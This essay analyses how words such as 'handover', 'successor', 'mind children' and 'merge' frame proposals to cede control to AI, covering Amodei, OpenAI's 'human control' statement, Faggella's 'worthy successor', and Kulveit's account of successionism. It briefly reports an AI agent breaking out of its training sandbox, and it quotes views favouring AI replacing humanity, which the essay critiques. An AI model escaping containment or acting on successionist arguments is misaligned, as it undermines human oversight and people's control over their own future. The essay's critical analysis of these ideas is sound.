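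The Axios headline made Amodei's denial easier. In the report, some Anthropic employees believe in handing over authority, and the critics think this would end in the loss of free will. The headline mentions only free will, so Amodei could honestly reject it without saying what his employees believe. According to *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he also wrote that handing governance to AI is a bad idea and that the argument against autocracy applies to it word for word. That argument is that people should not give up governing themselves even if an autocrat would decide more efficiently.

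Mowshowitz's complaint that the Axios framing was uncharitable is partly fair, because nobody would call a coding session a "surrender". But Mills's sources were talking about superintelligent systems with authority that people might otherwise fight to keep, and "some decision-making power" is, if anything, a mild description of that.

### Three wordings and the five questions

The five questions can expose harsh wording as well as soft wording. A phrase is a dysphemism for ceding control if it hides or misstates one of the answers and so makes an arrangement harder to accept than a plain description would. The table applies the questions to the Axios headline, a sentence Wang wrote on X ("We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI") and Amodei's distinction.

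| Question | "Surrendering human free will" | "'Handover' of society to AI" | AI governing versus AI completing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up control, and did they agree? | Humans in general; "surrender" suggests they lost a fight | No answer; society is the thing handed over | Governing: society, which should never agree. Tasks: whoever uses the system |
| Who receives it? | AI | AI | AI |
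| Over which decisions? | Every choice a person makes | Everything society decides | Governing: none. Tasks: driving, designing a cancer drug, writing software |
| Can people take it back? | "Surrender" suggests not | No answer | Some uses may need to slow down or stop |
| What happens to people afterwards? | They lose their free will | No answer | Tasks: economic gains and saved lives, but perhaps severe job losses |

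The headline gets the third and fifth answers wrong. An AI government that set taxes and ran the police would still leave citizens free to choose their friends and opinions. They would have lost political power, which is serious, but the headline exaggerates the loss. "Surrender" is more defensible because it suggests that people could not easily reverse the decision, which is true of the largest versions of handover, such as Alexander's godlike AI. But the word is misleading about self-driving cars, which Mills says supporters use to make their case.

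In his sentence, Wang describes society as an object that changes hands, without saying who hands it over. The quotation marks around "handover" suggest he regards the word as somebody else's euphemism. He wrote the sentence after a mathematical breakthrough by Anthropic, whose models compete with Meta's. But he also gave a reason for concern, saying he found it hard to imagine people controlling AI systems that improve themselves without restraint.

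Amodei's distinction is the most informative for a listener because it gives examples of the decisions involved. Its weakness is that many acts of government are also tasks. The minister in the invented example could say that AI systems would merely complete three tasks from beginning to end: setting taxes, paying welfare and directing the police. An autonomous weapon also completes a task when it selects whom to kill, which is among the gravest decisions a state makes.

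Amodei doesn't rely entirely on the distinction between tasks and government. He counts writing software as a task, yet he says people may need to limit AI systems that write the software for their own successors, because AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone could control. That limit is about whether people can still supervise the work, which is closer to what worries opponents of handover than the distinction is.

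### Whether the denial fits Amodei's record

Williams did not believe the denial. In his post of 5 December, he argued that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams has a political cause of his own. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he had called on "humanists" to take over leadership from the effective altruism movement, which he considers too close to the AI companies.

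Mowshowitz came to the opposite conclusion. He compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found that, as far as he knew, they matched. Claude Opus found no mismatch either, but it is one of Anthropic's own models, so its agreement doesn't add much. The closest thing he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 slide, which he doubts the company had fully approved.

The remark about safety-critical cases fits Amodei's distinction well enough if he had things like self-driving cars in mind. His 2024 essay fits it less well, because deciding how to distribute a society's resources is a large part of governing. But he described that economy as one possibility among others, and said that the AI systems' decisions could derive from human values. Zhou read the essay as describing a future in which AI does everything essential and people live off the results. All this shows that Amodei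 has been willing to imagine AI systems in roles that many people would call government, but it doesn't amount to a proposal to give an all-powerful AI ultimate control, which is what Williams means by handover.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. He could answer Williams better by saying whether distributing resources counts as governing than by repeating that he opposes AI government. The other leaders' statements are evidence about Anthropic, not about what Amodei believes, so his denial and Mills's report about his employees could both be true.

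Amodei can cite more than his essays in his defense. Early in November, Anthropic said it would not be safe to let Claude build the next frontier model by itself without meaningful human oversight and understanding. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that Amodei has since published another essay, which lists five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Someone who secretly wanted to hand over control would have little reason to ask for laws that could prevent it, though they might still want such laws to make the handover safer.

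In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026), whose new book argues that the AI race can be stopped, objects on different grounds that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines meant to replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. This raises the question of consent before AI is built, so even voter control over every later use would not answer the objection. It applies equally to OpenAI and Meta.

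### What "human control" commits a company to

Amodei also accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for using phrases such as "human control and agency" without substantially changing what their companies build. 凤凰网 summarized this as an attack on slogans. In his view, all the companies are releasing models that automate more and more work while saying they understand the risks and have safeguards.

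Mowshowitz makes a similar charge against nearly everyone, including Anthropic. He thinks most AI companies know the public doesn't want a handover but have no better plan. Meanwhile they talk of doing something democratic and use "applause light terms", phrases that win approval without committing the speaker to anything. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not building superintelligence.

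On 30 November, five days after the Axios report, OpenAI set out its position in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build a version that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". "Surrender" was by then the usual verb for what each side said it opposed.

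The statement proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity gives companies a number to agree on, but it doesn't measure control. A government could hand its welfare system to an AI model much less capable than the limit allows, and an AI company could keep a much more capable model under close supervision.

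On other points the statement commits OpenAI to very little. As Constantin notes, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is true for now, but it would no longer be true if companies agreed on a number and let outsiders check it.

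There is some evidence of OpenAI's good faith beyond its statements. By its own account, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September after an agent broke out of its isolated training environment, and it lost ground to competitors as a result. This also explains why OpenAI wants rules that bind everyone, since a company that stops by itself falls behind. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that organizations end up bringing it about faster whatever their original goal.

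The title "People must remain in control of the future" is vague about which people. If one chief executive commanded an obedient superintelligence, a person would be in control, though everyone else would have lost most of their power. OpenAI addresses this problem in *Built for broad benefit*, which calls both for powerful systems to remain "subject to human control" and for power not to end up with a few companies, governments or individuals. In August, Ball (2026) warned in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that people could be on the way to disempowerment even if they kept voting. He also quoted James Madison's doubts about "parchment barriers", written limits with nothing behind them to stop the powerful, and OpenAI's own proposal will be one of these until somebody can enforce it.

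The title is also vague about which decisions people would keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes another OpenAI post, in which the company expects people to keep the job of "deciding what is worth doing". In the same post, OpenAI expects AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, working with its staff. People who choose the goals may still be in control, but only if they can tell whether the systems are pursuing those goals.

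"Human control" can work as a euphemism. A plain description of OpenAI's position would be "We will keep building more capable AI. We want all companies to accept limits that rise over time, but nobody has set the first one." Someone who read only the title would not learn this, and would probably feel more reassured than someone who knew it. The full statement is more open, because it openly calls building smarter AI "imperative".

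The computer scientist Boaz Barak has said more about how people could stay in control. He proposes using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keeping well-behaved systems far enough ahead to hold dangerous ones in check. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks that people will quickly lose control on the present course, and that his proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz praised Barak's post but also took it as proof that there is no plan. Still, Barak has identified what is missing, a way to set the cap, so other people can work on it.

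### How far this was a euphemism treadmill

"Handover" has picked up bad associations, which is the first step on Pinker's euphemism treadmill. In Teslo's account, it was still optimists' name for a future they hoped for. Two weeks later Wang put it in quotation marks, and by 3 December Mowshowitz had used "Beware the Handover" as a title. Pinker would predict this change if people disliked the idea itself and the mild name had only delayed their reaction.

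"Handover" became an accusation in about six weeks, which is unusually fast. "Geriatric" took decades to become contemptuous, and nobody set out to make it so, whereas the change in "handover" was helped along by writers who opposed the idea and executives who gained from a competitor's embarrassment. Some of them also replaced it with harsher words such as "surrender" and "forfeiture", the reverse of the euphemism treadmill, in which milder words replace tainted ones.

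Supporters haven't clearly moved on to a new word either. Their position may be too recent for that, or they may see no need, since the people who defend it most openly were never trying to hide it. Opponents do have a new term, "human sovereignty", which Marshall used to describe the debate in TIME on 1 December. The phrase favours their side, because hardly anyone would argue against sovereignty. But like "human control", it doesn't specify which humans are in charge, so a country whose dictator alone commanded its AI systems would still count as sovereign.

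## Mind children and worthy successors

"Mind children", "offspring" and "successor" present AI systems as heirs, and people usually think well of parents who let their children go and of rulers who step down in good time. "Handover" does not imply any such relationship. The three terms are decades older than the dispute over handoverism. The writers who popularized them also gave arguments, some of which do not depend on the family imagery.

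### Moravec, Sutton and Hanson

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots as intelligent as people to be common within fifty years. People would live off the robots' work for a time, he wrote, but the robots would eventually leave to seek their own fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

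In the same prologue, Moravec also gives a harsher description, of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which implies that the progeny take power without a right to it. Readers of the book see both descriptions within a few pages, but people who know only the title see just the gentle one. In *Robot* (1999), he advised humanity to give its mind children every advantage and to bow out once it had nothing more to contribute. He also thought people could arrange a comfortable but temporary retirement by building tame superintelligences to look after them.

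Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, argues that succession is coming whatever people feel about it. His argument, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that humanity has no single government and no consensus about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

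The last step is plausible if the gap in intelligence is large enough, although among humans the most intelligent people rarely run countries. The first step is weaker, because governments that agreed on little else still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrain because it is worth far more to whoever has it, but Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, and the difficulty of restraining AI isn't enough to establish that.

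Inevitability wouldn't make AI systems anyone's children either, and Sutton doesn't claim that it would. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He uses "offspring" to recommend a feeling, and he is unusually candid in admitting that listeners could choose a different one. In the summary of a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommended embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

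Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable. If succession will happen whatever people want, it will be imposed on those who don't want it. He might answer that they would lose little, since he thinks most people have no say over nuclear weapons and even citizens have little control over their governments. But a small share of control is still worth having, and voters who each had a tiny share have removed many governments.

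The economist Robin Hanson uses "descendants" for anything our civilization gives rise to, including AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) and other essays, he argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of how far the future will drift from us. Our biological descendants would probably hold values that shock us, just as ours would shock our ancestors, and no generation has been able to prevent this. AI systems that grow out of human culture would at least inherit some of it. Hanson would rely on law and property to keep the peace, and has proposed that people insure themselves against robots taking most jobs.

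His argument is effective against anyone who assumes that a future without AI would preserve present-day values. It is less effective as reassurance, because he uses "descendants" for both heirs who outlive us and heirs who displace us.

### What Faggella means by "worthy"

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company called Emerj, thinks humanity should eventually build a "worthy successor". In May 2024, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, he explained that he meant an intelligence to which you would be comfortable giving the keys to the future. He called the phrase "intentionally subjective" and accepted that some people would say no machine could ever qualify.

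He gave two reasons for wanting a successor. The first is that everything people value, from romantic love to creative work, became possible only when evolution produced minds complex enough to value it. A sea snail has no such goals. It would be surprising if humans had already found all the good there is, so greater minds should be able to find more. The second is that an asteroid or a hostile alien species might one day destroy a civilization that had stayed merely human.

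The argument about sea snails is a good reason to think that better things than human life are possible. It doesn't show that humans have to make way for them, since sea snails still exist alongside humans.

For Faggella, a worthy successor would preferably be conscious. It would protect life, keep discovering new kinds of good, and not use up the universe on one narrow goal. An unconscious system that consumed stars just to capture energy would be unworthy, however brilliant its methods. He suggested that a system could convince him of its worth by explaining ideas that no human would have discovered and telling him about its aims and inner life. It could use a device connected to his brain to let him sample experiences as remote from his own as his are from a gerbil's. It could also produce things out of thin air, such as a spaceship, or tuna tartare with a glass of wine. If it did all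 this, he would probably tell it to take the keys.

A system could pass these tests without meeting the conditions. It could describe a rich inner life without having one, because it would have learned from people who describe theirs. If the device gave Faggella an astonishing experience, that would show that the system could stimulate his brain, which a drug can also do. If the system made tuna tartare out of thin air, that would show that it was powerful, but power is also what would make the wrong successor dangerous.

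In the same interview, Faggella acknowledged the problem of consciousness, calling it miserable that science has made so little progress on the subject while AI has advanced so fast. Taken strictly, his condition implies that nobody should cede control yet, because nobody could tell whether the system was worthy. He also said he was not arguing for a race to superintelligence and would not accept just any successor. "Worthy" is therefore a real requirement, and could even be a reason to stop.

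Scott Alexander has set similar conditions. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he wonders whether AI systems built on deep learning would be conscious, since human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and these systems have nothing like them. He would be more willing to accept AI systems as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, but he isn't sure that many copies of GPT working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He would also like them to have art and curiosity. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips would still study physics to make better paperclip machines, but it might have no use for music.

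These conditions all concern the successor's qualities. They don't require the consent of the people it would succeed, and they barely address how those people would fare. Faggella considered adding good treatment of humans as a condition, but he doubted how far anyone could trust such a promise and was not optimistic about humanity's place afterwards. He expects our "attenuation" soon and hopes it won't be violent. "Attenuation", an engineering term for the weakening of a signal, is a better example of a euphemism than "worthy successor" because it doesn't specify whether people will be fewer, less powerful or dead.

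"Successor" similarly doesn't specify what happens to the predecessor. Henry IV succeeded Richard II by deposing him in 1399, and Richard died in captivity within months. The podcast's host suggested that AI systems might adopt a custom of some royal courts, in which a new king lets the old one retire in the hope that his own successor will do the same for him. Faggella replied that such customs arose because they served the new king's interests, and that a vastly more powerful mind might not have those interests.

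The word "successor" can also cover very different futures. In his podcast series about worthy successors, Faggella titled the episode with the astronomer Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* and the one with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*. People might still have a place in the second future. Two guests could therefore agree that humanity should have a worthy successor but disagree about whether that successor should include any humans.

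### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The reporter Sigal Samuel attended it for her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Other guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, and think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

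In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, we should let it. The audience applauded loudly. The image makes replacement look harmless, because nobody minds if a burnt-out torch is thrown away once it has lit another. But a torch gets nothing from its flame. Even if people carry consciousness on behalf of the universe, it is also their own life, which they lose if AI carries it instead.

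Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI systems learned from human text, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that. He didn't mention consciousness or any of Faggella's other conditions for a worthy successor. By his standard, even a chatbot from 2025 would carry on the human spirit if it somehow outlasted humanity.

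This was one remark over cocktails, and Samuel, who opposes successionism, chose which remarks to print. Others in the group hoped to enhance humans or combine them with AI, and not everyone accepted the label "successionist". The phrase seems to have made it possible for people with incompatible hopes to attend the same event.

The event's name can hardly have softened the subject for those present, since they discussed human extinction openly. They were more careful with outsiders, and Samuel could attend only if she agreed to name no one she quoted except the keynote speakers. The organizers knew their view was taboo, so they probably knew that stating it plainly would meet more resistance elsewhere than the event's name did.

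### Where the parent-child comparison fails

A man dies at eighty and leaves his house to his fifty-year-old daughter. He brought her up, he chose to leave her the house, and he could not have kept it. When people call AI systems "our children", they may carry over their good feelings about such a family without noticing how little else about it applies to AI.

One of those feelings is affection. Parents love a baby before they know what it will become, and adults often care for a frail parent out of an attachment formed over years. A few companies make AI systems, and most of the people who would live under those systems had no part in making them. To those people, an AI system is at best like a neighbour's child, whom they can wish well without owing the child their house.

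Sutton favours pride as a response to AI successors. Parents may be proud of a daughter who becomes a surgeon, but she still needs their consent before she operates on them. Similarly, people can admire what AI systems achieve and still refuse them power. Patel made the related objection that the Nazis were human too, and that if people expected the next generation to be Nazis, kinship would not make them comfortable about handing over power. He thought people should do for AI what good parents do for children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to cause harm, but not planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

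Parents are also supposed to let go. Sutton appealed to this duty when he asked a journalist whether anyone would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Hardly any parent would. But parents who let go of a child give up control over the child's life and keep control over their own. If the child grows up to be violent, the police can make an arrest and a court can order prison, because no grown child is stronger than everyone else combined. Sutton's question may be a good reason not to destroy an AI system that has feelings, but someone could accept that and still not want the system to set taxes.

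The comparison to children is most misleading about death. Parents grow old whether or not they have children, so an heir doesn't usually displace anyone. That is why the handover between generations, which Bentham's Bulldog used to defend AI rule, seems innocent. Humanity has no fixed lifespan. Sutton told the same journalist that most species eventually go extinct, which is true, but a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and ours is about 300,000 years old. If AI systems took over in the 2030s, someone who is thirty now would still be in the middle of life. For that person, Moravec's "fade away" could mean a comfortable life without influence, poverty because nobody needs human work, or an early death.

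Many of these supposed parents also have real children, whom they expect to inherit the world. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, has written that he keeps hearing the "crazy" idea at AI conferences that people with children become too committed to the human species. He told the *Journal* that the people who think this way are few but hold very influential positions. If he is right, some AI researchers regard parenthood as a source of bias, while others, or possibly the same ones, ask the public to feel like parents towards AI. His evidence is limited to conversations he recalls. Still, a father who objects to AI succession because he wants his daughter to have a say in her own future is putting his child first, as the metaphor implies parents should.

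### Choosing an AI system as an heir

The comparison fails as an argument for AI rule, but family words can also express the more modest claim that something of value could pass to non-biological heirs. Adoptive parents have heirs who don't share their genes, and a teacher without children may see former students as the people who will carry on the work. If AI systems had rich conscious lives, it would be strange to call a future full of them worthless because they were made of silicon. "Heir" is a reasonable word for this claim, and it is hard to think of a plainer one.

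An online exchange about successionism began with an opponent's essay that distinguished two things a successionist might want. One is a future that humans no longer steer, and the other is a future without humans, in which AI systems have all the experiences that matter. The metaphor of inheritance blurs the two, because heirs normally take control of an estate after its owner has died.

The opponent then imagined someone who wants to replace forests with plastic plants that are "better" on every property anyone can name. One commenter called this a poor idea of a better forest and described a good one, with trees as tall as redwoods that had natural handholds, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, bears that never attacked people, and no mosquitoes. The commenter would be "elated" if such a forest existed somewhere, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because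 variety has value too.

The same commenter imagined a future person who knows a compassionate, poetic AI system called Claude 17, prefers it to any children they might have, and decides, "I'll let him continue as my descendant". The commenter asked why people who expect to agree after getting to know such systems, and don't expect the systems to have tricked them, shouldn't agree now.

This is hard to fault as a choice about one's own life. The person gives up having children, knows who the heir is, and takes nothing away from anyone else. They can change their mind for as long as they are able to have a child. They use "descendant" sincerely, and the word hides none of the answers to the five questions. But the case depends on knowing a particular AI system well, and Claude 17 doesn't exist yet, which is a reason not to agree in advance.

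Another commenter cared about their own survival but felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AI systems. When asked whether they would therefore toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot, they said they didn't plan to have children because they would rather work on other things, including robots, but that existing robots were not generally superior to babies. Hanson's argument about distant descendants has a similar appeal and a similar limit. A takeover within one lifetime would skip the several hundred generations that would otherwise live over those 10,000 years, each of which could bring up the next and argue with it.

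The phrase "our offspring" softens the proposal when it turns a choice that one person could make into a choice for everyone, because "our" includes people who never wanted an AI heir. The person who adopts Claude 17 can leave it their savings, but not their neighbours' votes. Similarly, good reasons for adding the commenter's wonderful forest are not enough to justify replacing every existing forest with it. When someone says that AI systems will be our heirs, a listener can ask whether they mean in addition to human children or instead of them.

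The commenter had a good reply to anyone who thinks consent settles the matter. The opponent had urged people to defend their own part of the universe without having to prove they deserve it. But AI developers could use the same argument to defend their companies, and powerful AI systems could use it to defend whatever they had acquired. Gradual disempowerment could also happen entirely through legal sales and contracts. So besides individual consent, people would need some way to decide together what nobody may sell, as they already have with votes.

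"Successionism", the critics' word, can also mislead. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI succession still want transformed, posthuman versions of themselves to take over from our biological species. Torres thinks the label makes a widespread wish for the end of biological humanity look like the view of a small sect. A voter who opposed only "successionism" could overlook these people, although their plan might leave ordinary humans just as badly off.

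### Kulveit's explanation of why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers successionism false and dangerous, and in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) he tried to explain why people adopt it anyway. He starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who builds AI may want to be a good person with a good future ahead, but may also believe that the technology could push humanity aside or kill everyone. Ideas that relieve this tension tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Kulveit writes that the most successful story would be "By working on AI, you are the hero." Builders who see AI systems as worthy heirs can regard the outcome they dreaded as an achievement.

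A commenter compared this to how people cope with death. Some accept it because worrying is pointless, some avoid the subject, and others decide that death is natural and gives life meaning. In this comparison, successionism corresponds to the last response. Kulveit added that AI systems may themselves spread softer versions of successionism. A chatbot persona that talks about partnership with humans, or claims to be conscious, may win users' sympathy, and those users may then pass its ideas on.

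Another commenter objected that all this explains a belief without testing whether it is true. People could explain almost any belief the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested, for example, that people worry about AI risk partly because they enjoy feeling they have a secret and important insight. This may be true of a few, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The commenter thought most successionists had reached their view by reasoning about ethics and consciousness. Another critic complained that nearly everyone who studies how ideas spread is looking for a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

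Kulveit replied that he was not trying to explain every belief this way. He argued that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict events or cooperate, and because the arguments for it are poor. Questions about ultimate value are so hard that a clever person can find a profound-sounding reason for almost any answer. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described.

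This reply concedes most of the objection. If Kulveit's explanation is needed only because the arguments are bad, someone first has to show that they are bad, and the explanation can't do that. Faggella's argument about undiscovered kinds of good, for instance, is no weaker if it also cheers him up. Kulveit's account is more useful as a warning to people who already find the idea attractive. An AI developer who feels relieved at the thought of a worthy successor has a reason to check the argument again.

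Opponents have responded with slogans of their own. One reader turned Kulveit's counterarguments into short phrases, including "AI can't replace family and friends" and "ChatGPT 8 Wants Little Timmy's Atoms". The second phrase appeals to the same parental feelings as "mind children". It is also a dysphemism, because it presents the most violent form of succession as the only one. The reader later felt bad about writing slogans for a propaganda war, but another replied that people who want humanity to survive will need such slogans.

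Kulveit's theory can be tested. If successionism is attractive because it relieves distress, it should be most common among people who both work on advanced AI and believe AI could end humanity. People who are just as pessimistic but work on something else should find it less appealing, because they have no guilt to relieve. The conversations that Samuel and Lanier report are consistent with this, but both were listening to people in or around the AI industry, so neither could compare the two groups.

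## Merging with machines

Anyone who calls AI systems our children or successors accepts that others will run the future. Talk of merging with machines is more reassuring because it suggests that we will be part of whatever takes charge. But people use "merging" for at least four things: everyday reliance on devices, brain implants, the transfer of a mind into a computer, and a joint civilization of humans and AI systems. These could leave people with very different amounts of control.

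### From phones to uploaded minds

Altman wrote in *The Merge* in 2017 that the merge had already started because "our phones control us", our moods depend on social media, and our opinions come from search engines. He wrote that later forms might include electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that befriending a chatbot isn't a true merger, and that Altman means something far more radical. The first point is clearly right, since friends remain two people. A person can also leave a phone at home, though Altman found this kind of separation hard and wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet.

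Brain implants are closer to the ordinary meaning of "merging". In a LIFE cover story also titled *The Merge*, Vance explains that Silicon Valley uses the phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. His subject is Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. The implant reads signals from the part of his brain that controls movement, so he can move a cursor and play chess by thinking. Arbaugh has more control over his life than before, and he leaves no decisions to the device except how to interpret his signals.

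According to Fortune (2026), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He expected tiny devices in the brain first and later uploading, which means copying the patterns of a mind into a computer. He also expected the machine part of our intelligence to become vastly more powerful than the biological part. Kurzweil would still call the result human, because he thinks a person is a pattern and could survive a change of material. Even if he is right, an uploaded person would depend on whoever ran the computer, who might be able to pause or edit them.

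Altman's main argument relies on the fourth sense, a joint civilization. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so we should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". But joining bodies or minds would not remove the real danger of conflict, since humans already belong to one species and still fight wars. Compatible goals would prevent conflict, and two separate species could have those.

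Altman also thought the process "probably cannot be stopped". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) places him among those who present such changes as inevitable. Phones make inevitability seem plausible, because a reader who agrees that the merge has begun may feel committed to the rest of it, even though buying a phone doesn't mean agreeing to a brain implant.

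He was still using the word in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported. The Nation (2026) contrasted his 2017 essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The two are compatible if the human part of a merged system keeps making the important decisions, but the word "merge" doesn't imply that it would.

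### Who decides in a joint system

In 1998 the German carmaker Daimler-Benz and its smaller American rival Chrysler announced a "merger of equals" and named the new company DaimlerChrysler. Two years later, Chrysler still had its name, but most of its top managers had gone and it no longer ran itself. The chief executive, who came from Daimler, then said he had always wanted Chrysler to be a division, and that Chrysler's side would have refused the deal if he had said so at the start. A large shareholder sued for fraud and lost.

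A merger with AI could end the same way. The human part might set the goals and leave the methods to the machine, or it might have only a veto, or no say at all. A listener can find out which by asking what happens when the two parts disagree. Chrysler's managers at least knew when Daimler had overruled them, but if a brain implant influenced what people wanted, they might mistake the machine's decisions for their own.

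In a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future's *The Ultimate Team-Up*, the futurist John Smart wrote that people and their AI systems are creating a new symbiosis: "It is not a cage; it is a chrysalis." This appealing image suggests that people will emerge as something finer, but much of a caterpillar's body breaks down inside the chrysalis, and the change can't be reversed.

Smart's reason for optimism is that older forms of life don't disappear when new ones arise. For example, cells survived the arrival of multicellular bodies and became part of them. This is some reassurance that humans won't go extinct, but very little that they will stay in control, since the cells in a person's liver survive without any control over where that person lives.

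He also says we "falsely imagine" that we control the world, and that nature has always been in charge. If that were entirely true, people would have no control to lose. Nobody controls the weather, but people do decide tax rates and who goes to prison, and those are decisions they could cede to AI systems.

His practical advice gives people much more control than his image does. He wants individuals to control their own personal AI systems, as a counterweight to the large systems of companies and governments, and he tells readers never to let a single AI make a critical decision for them. He expects the personal systems to act as their owners' proxies, even while the owners sleep. If 3.5% of people directed theirs to boycott a corrupt company or send a regulator valid legal arguments, he thinks the powerful would probably have to change. He takes the figure from research on nonviolent movements.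 But people in those movements showed how much they cared by spending time and taking risks, and a regulator could more easily ignore messages that required neither.

### What the bandwidth numbers show

Musk's case for brain implants is that people communicate too slowly to work well with AI. Teslarati reports him saying that a faster link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem". In 2024 he said that without one, AI would get bored waiting for us: "It's like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). In September 2026 he said that people communicate at about 100 bits per second at their peak, and computers at a trillion. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports that he expects any technology that speeds up human communication to improve the alignment between people and machines.

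A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for instance, types two words a second, of about five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the total is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Other activities they list, from memorizing digits to recognizing objects, range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

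The same method works for text written by AI. If a system produces 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four characters each, it writes about 400 characters, or roughly 400 bits, per second. Systems vary, but the speed would have to be far lower than this assumed figure to change the conclusion.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
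| Reading English | 28–45 |
| One AI system writing (assumed speed) | 400 |
| A thousand copies of it writing | 400,000 |

One copy would write about forty times as fast as the typist and roughly ten times as fast as anyone could read. Musk's trillion makes the gap look far larger because it is a measure of raw signals, while the typist's 10 bits include only what affects the text. If we counted raw signals for people too, a single human eye would take in more than a billion bits per second.

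Zheng and Meister doubt that an implant would help. They call Musk's belief that his thoughts are faster than his fingers "the Musk illusion", and predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so he could just use a telephone. Angle also writes that human behaviour stays below 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, although his company, Paradromics, makes brain implants and would benefit from a higher number.

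Even if an implant raised someone's output from 10 to 50 bits per second, that person would supply only a ninth of the information in an exchange with one copy of the AI system, and almost none in an exchange with a thousand copies. The system could also send more proposals for approval. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and much less if it is predictable. Someone who approves 99 proposals out of 100 contributes about 0.08 bits each time. The committee in Kokotajlo's treaty example had stopped objecting, so it contributed almost nothing, and a faster connection would only have let it approve more treaties.

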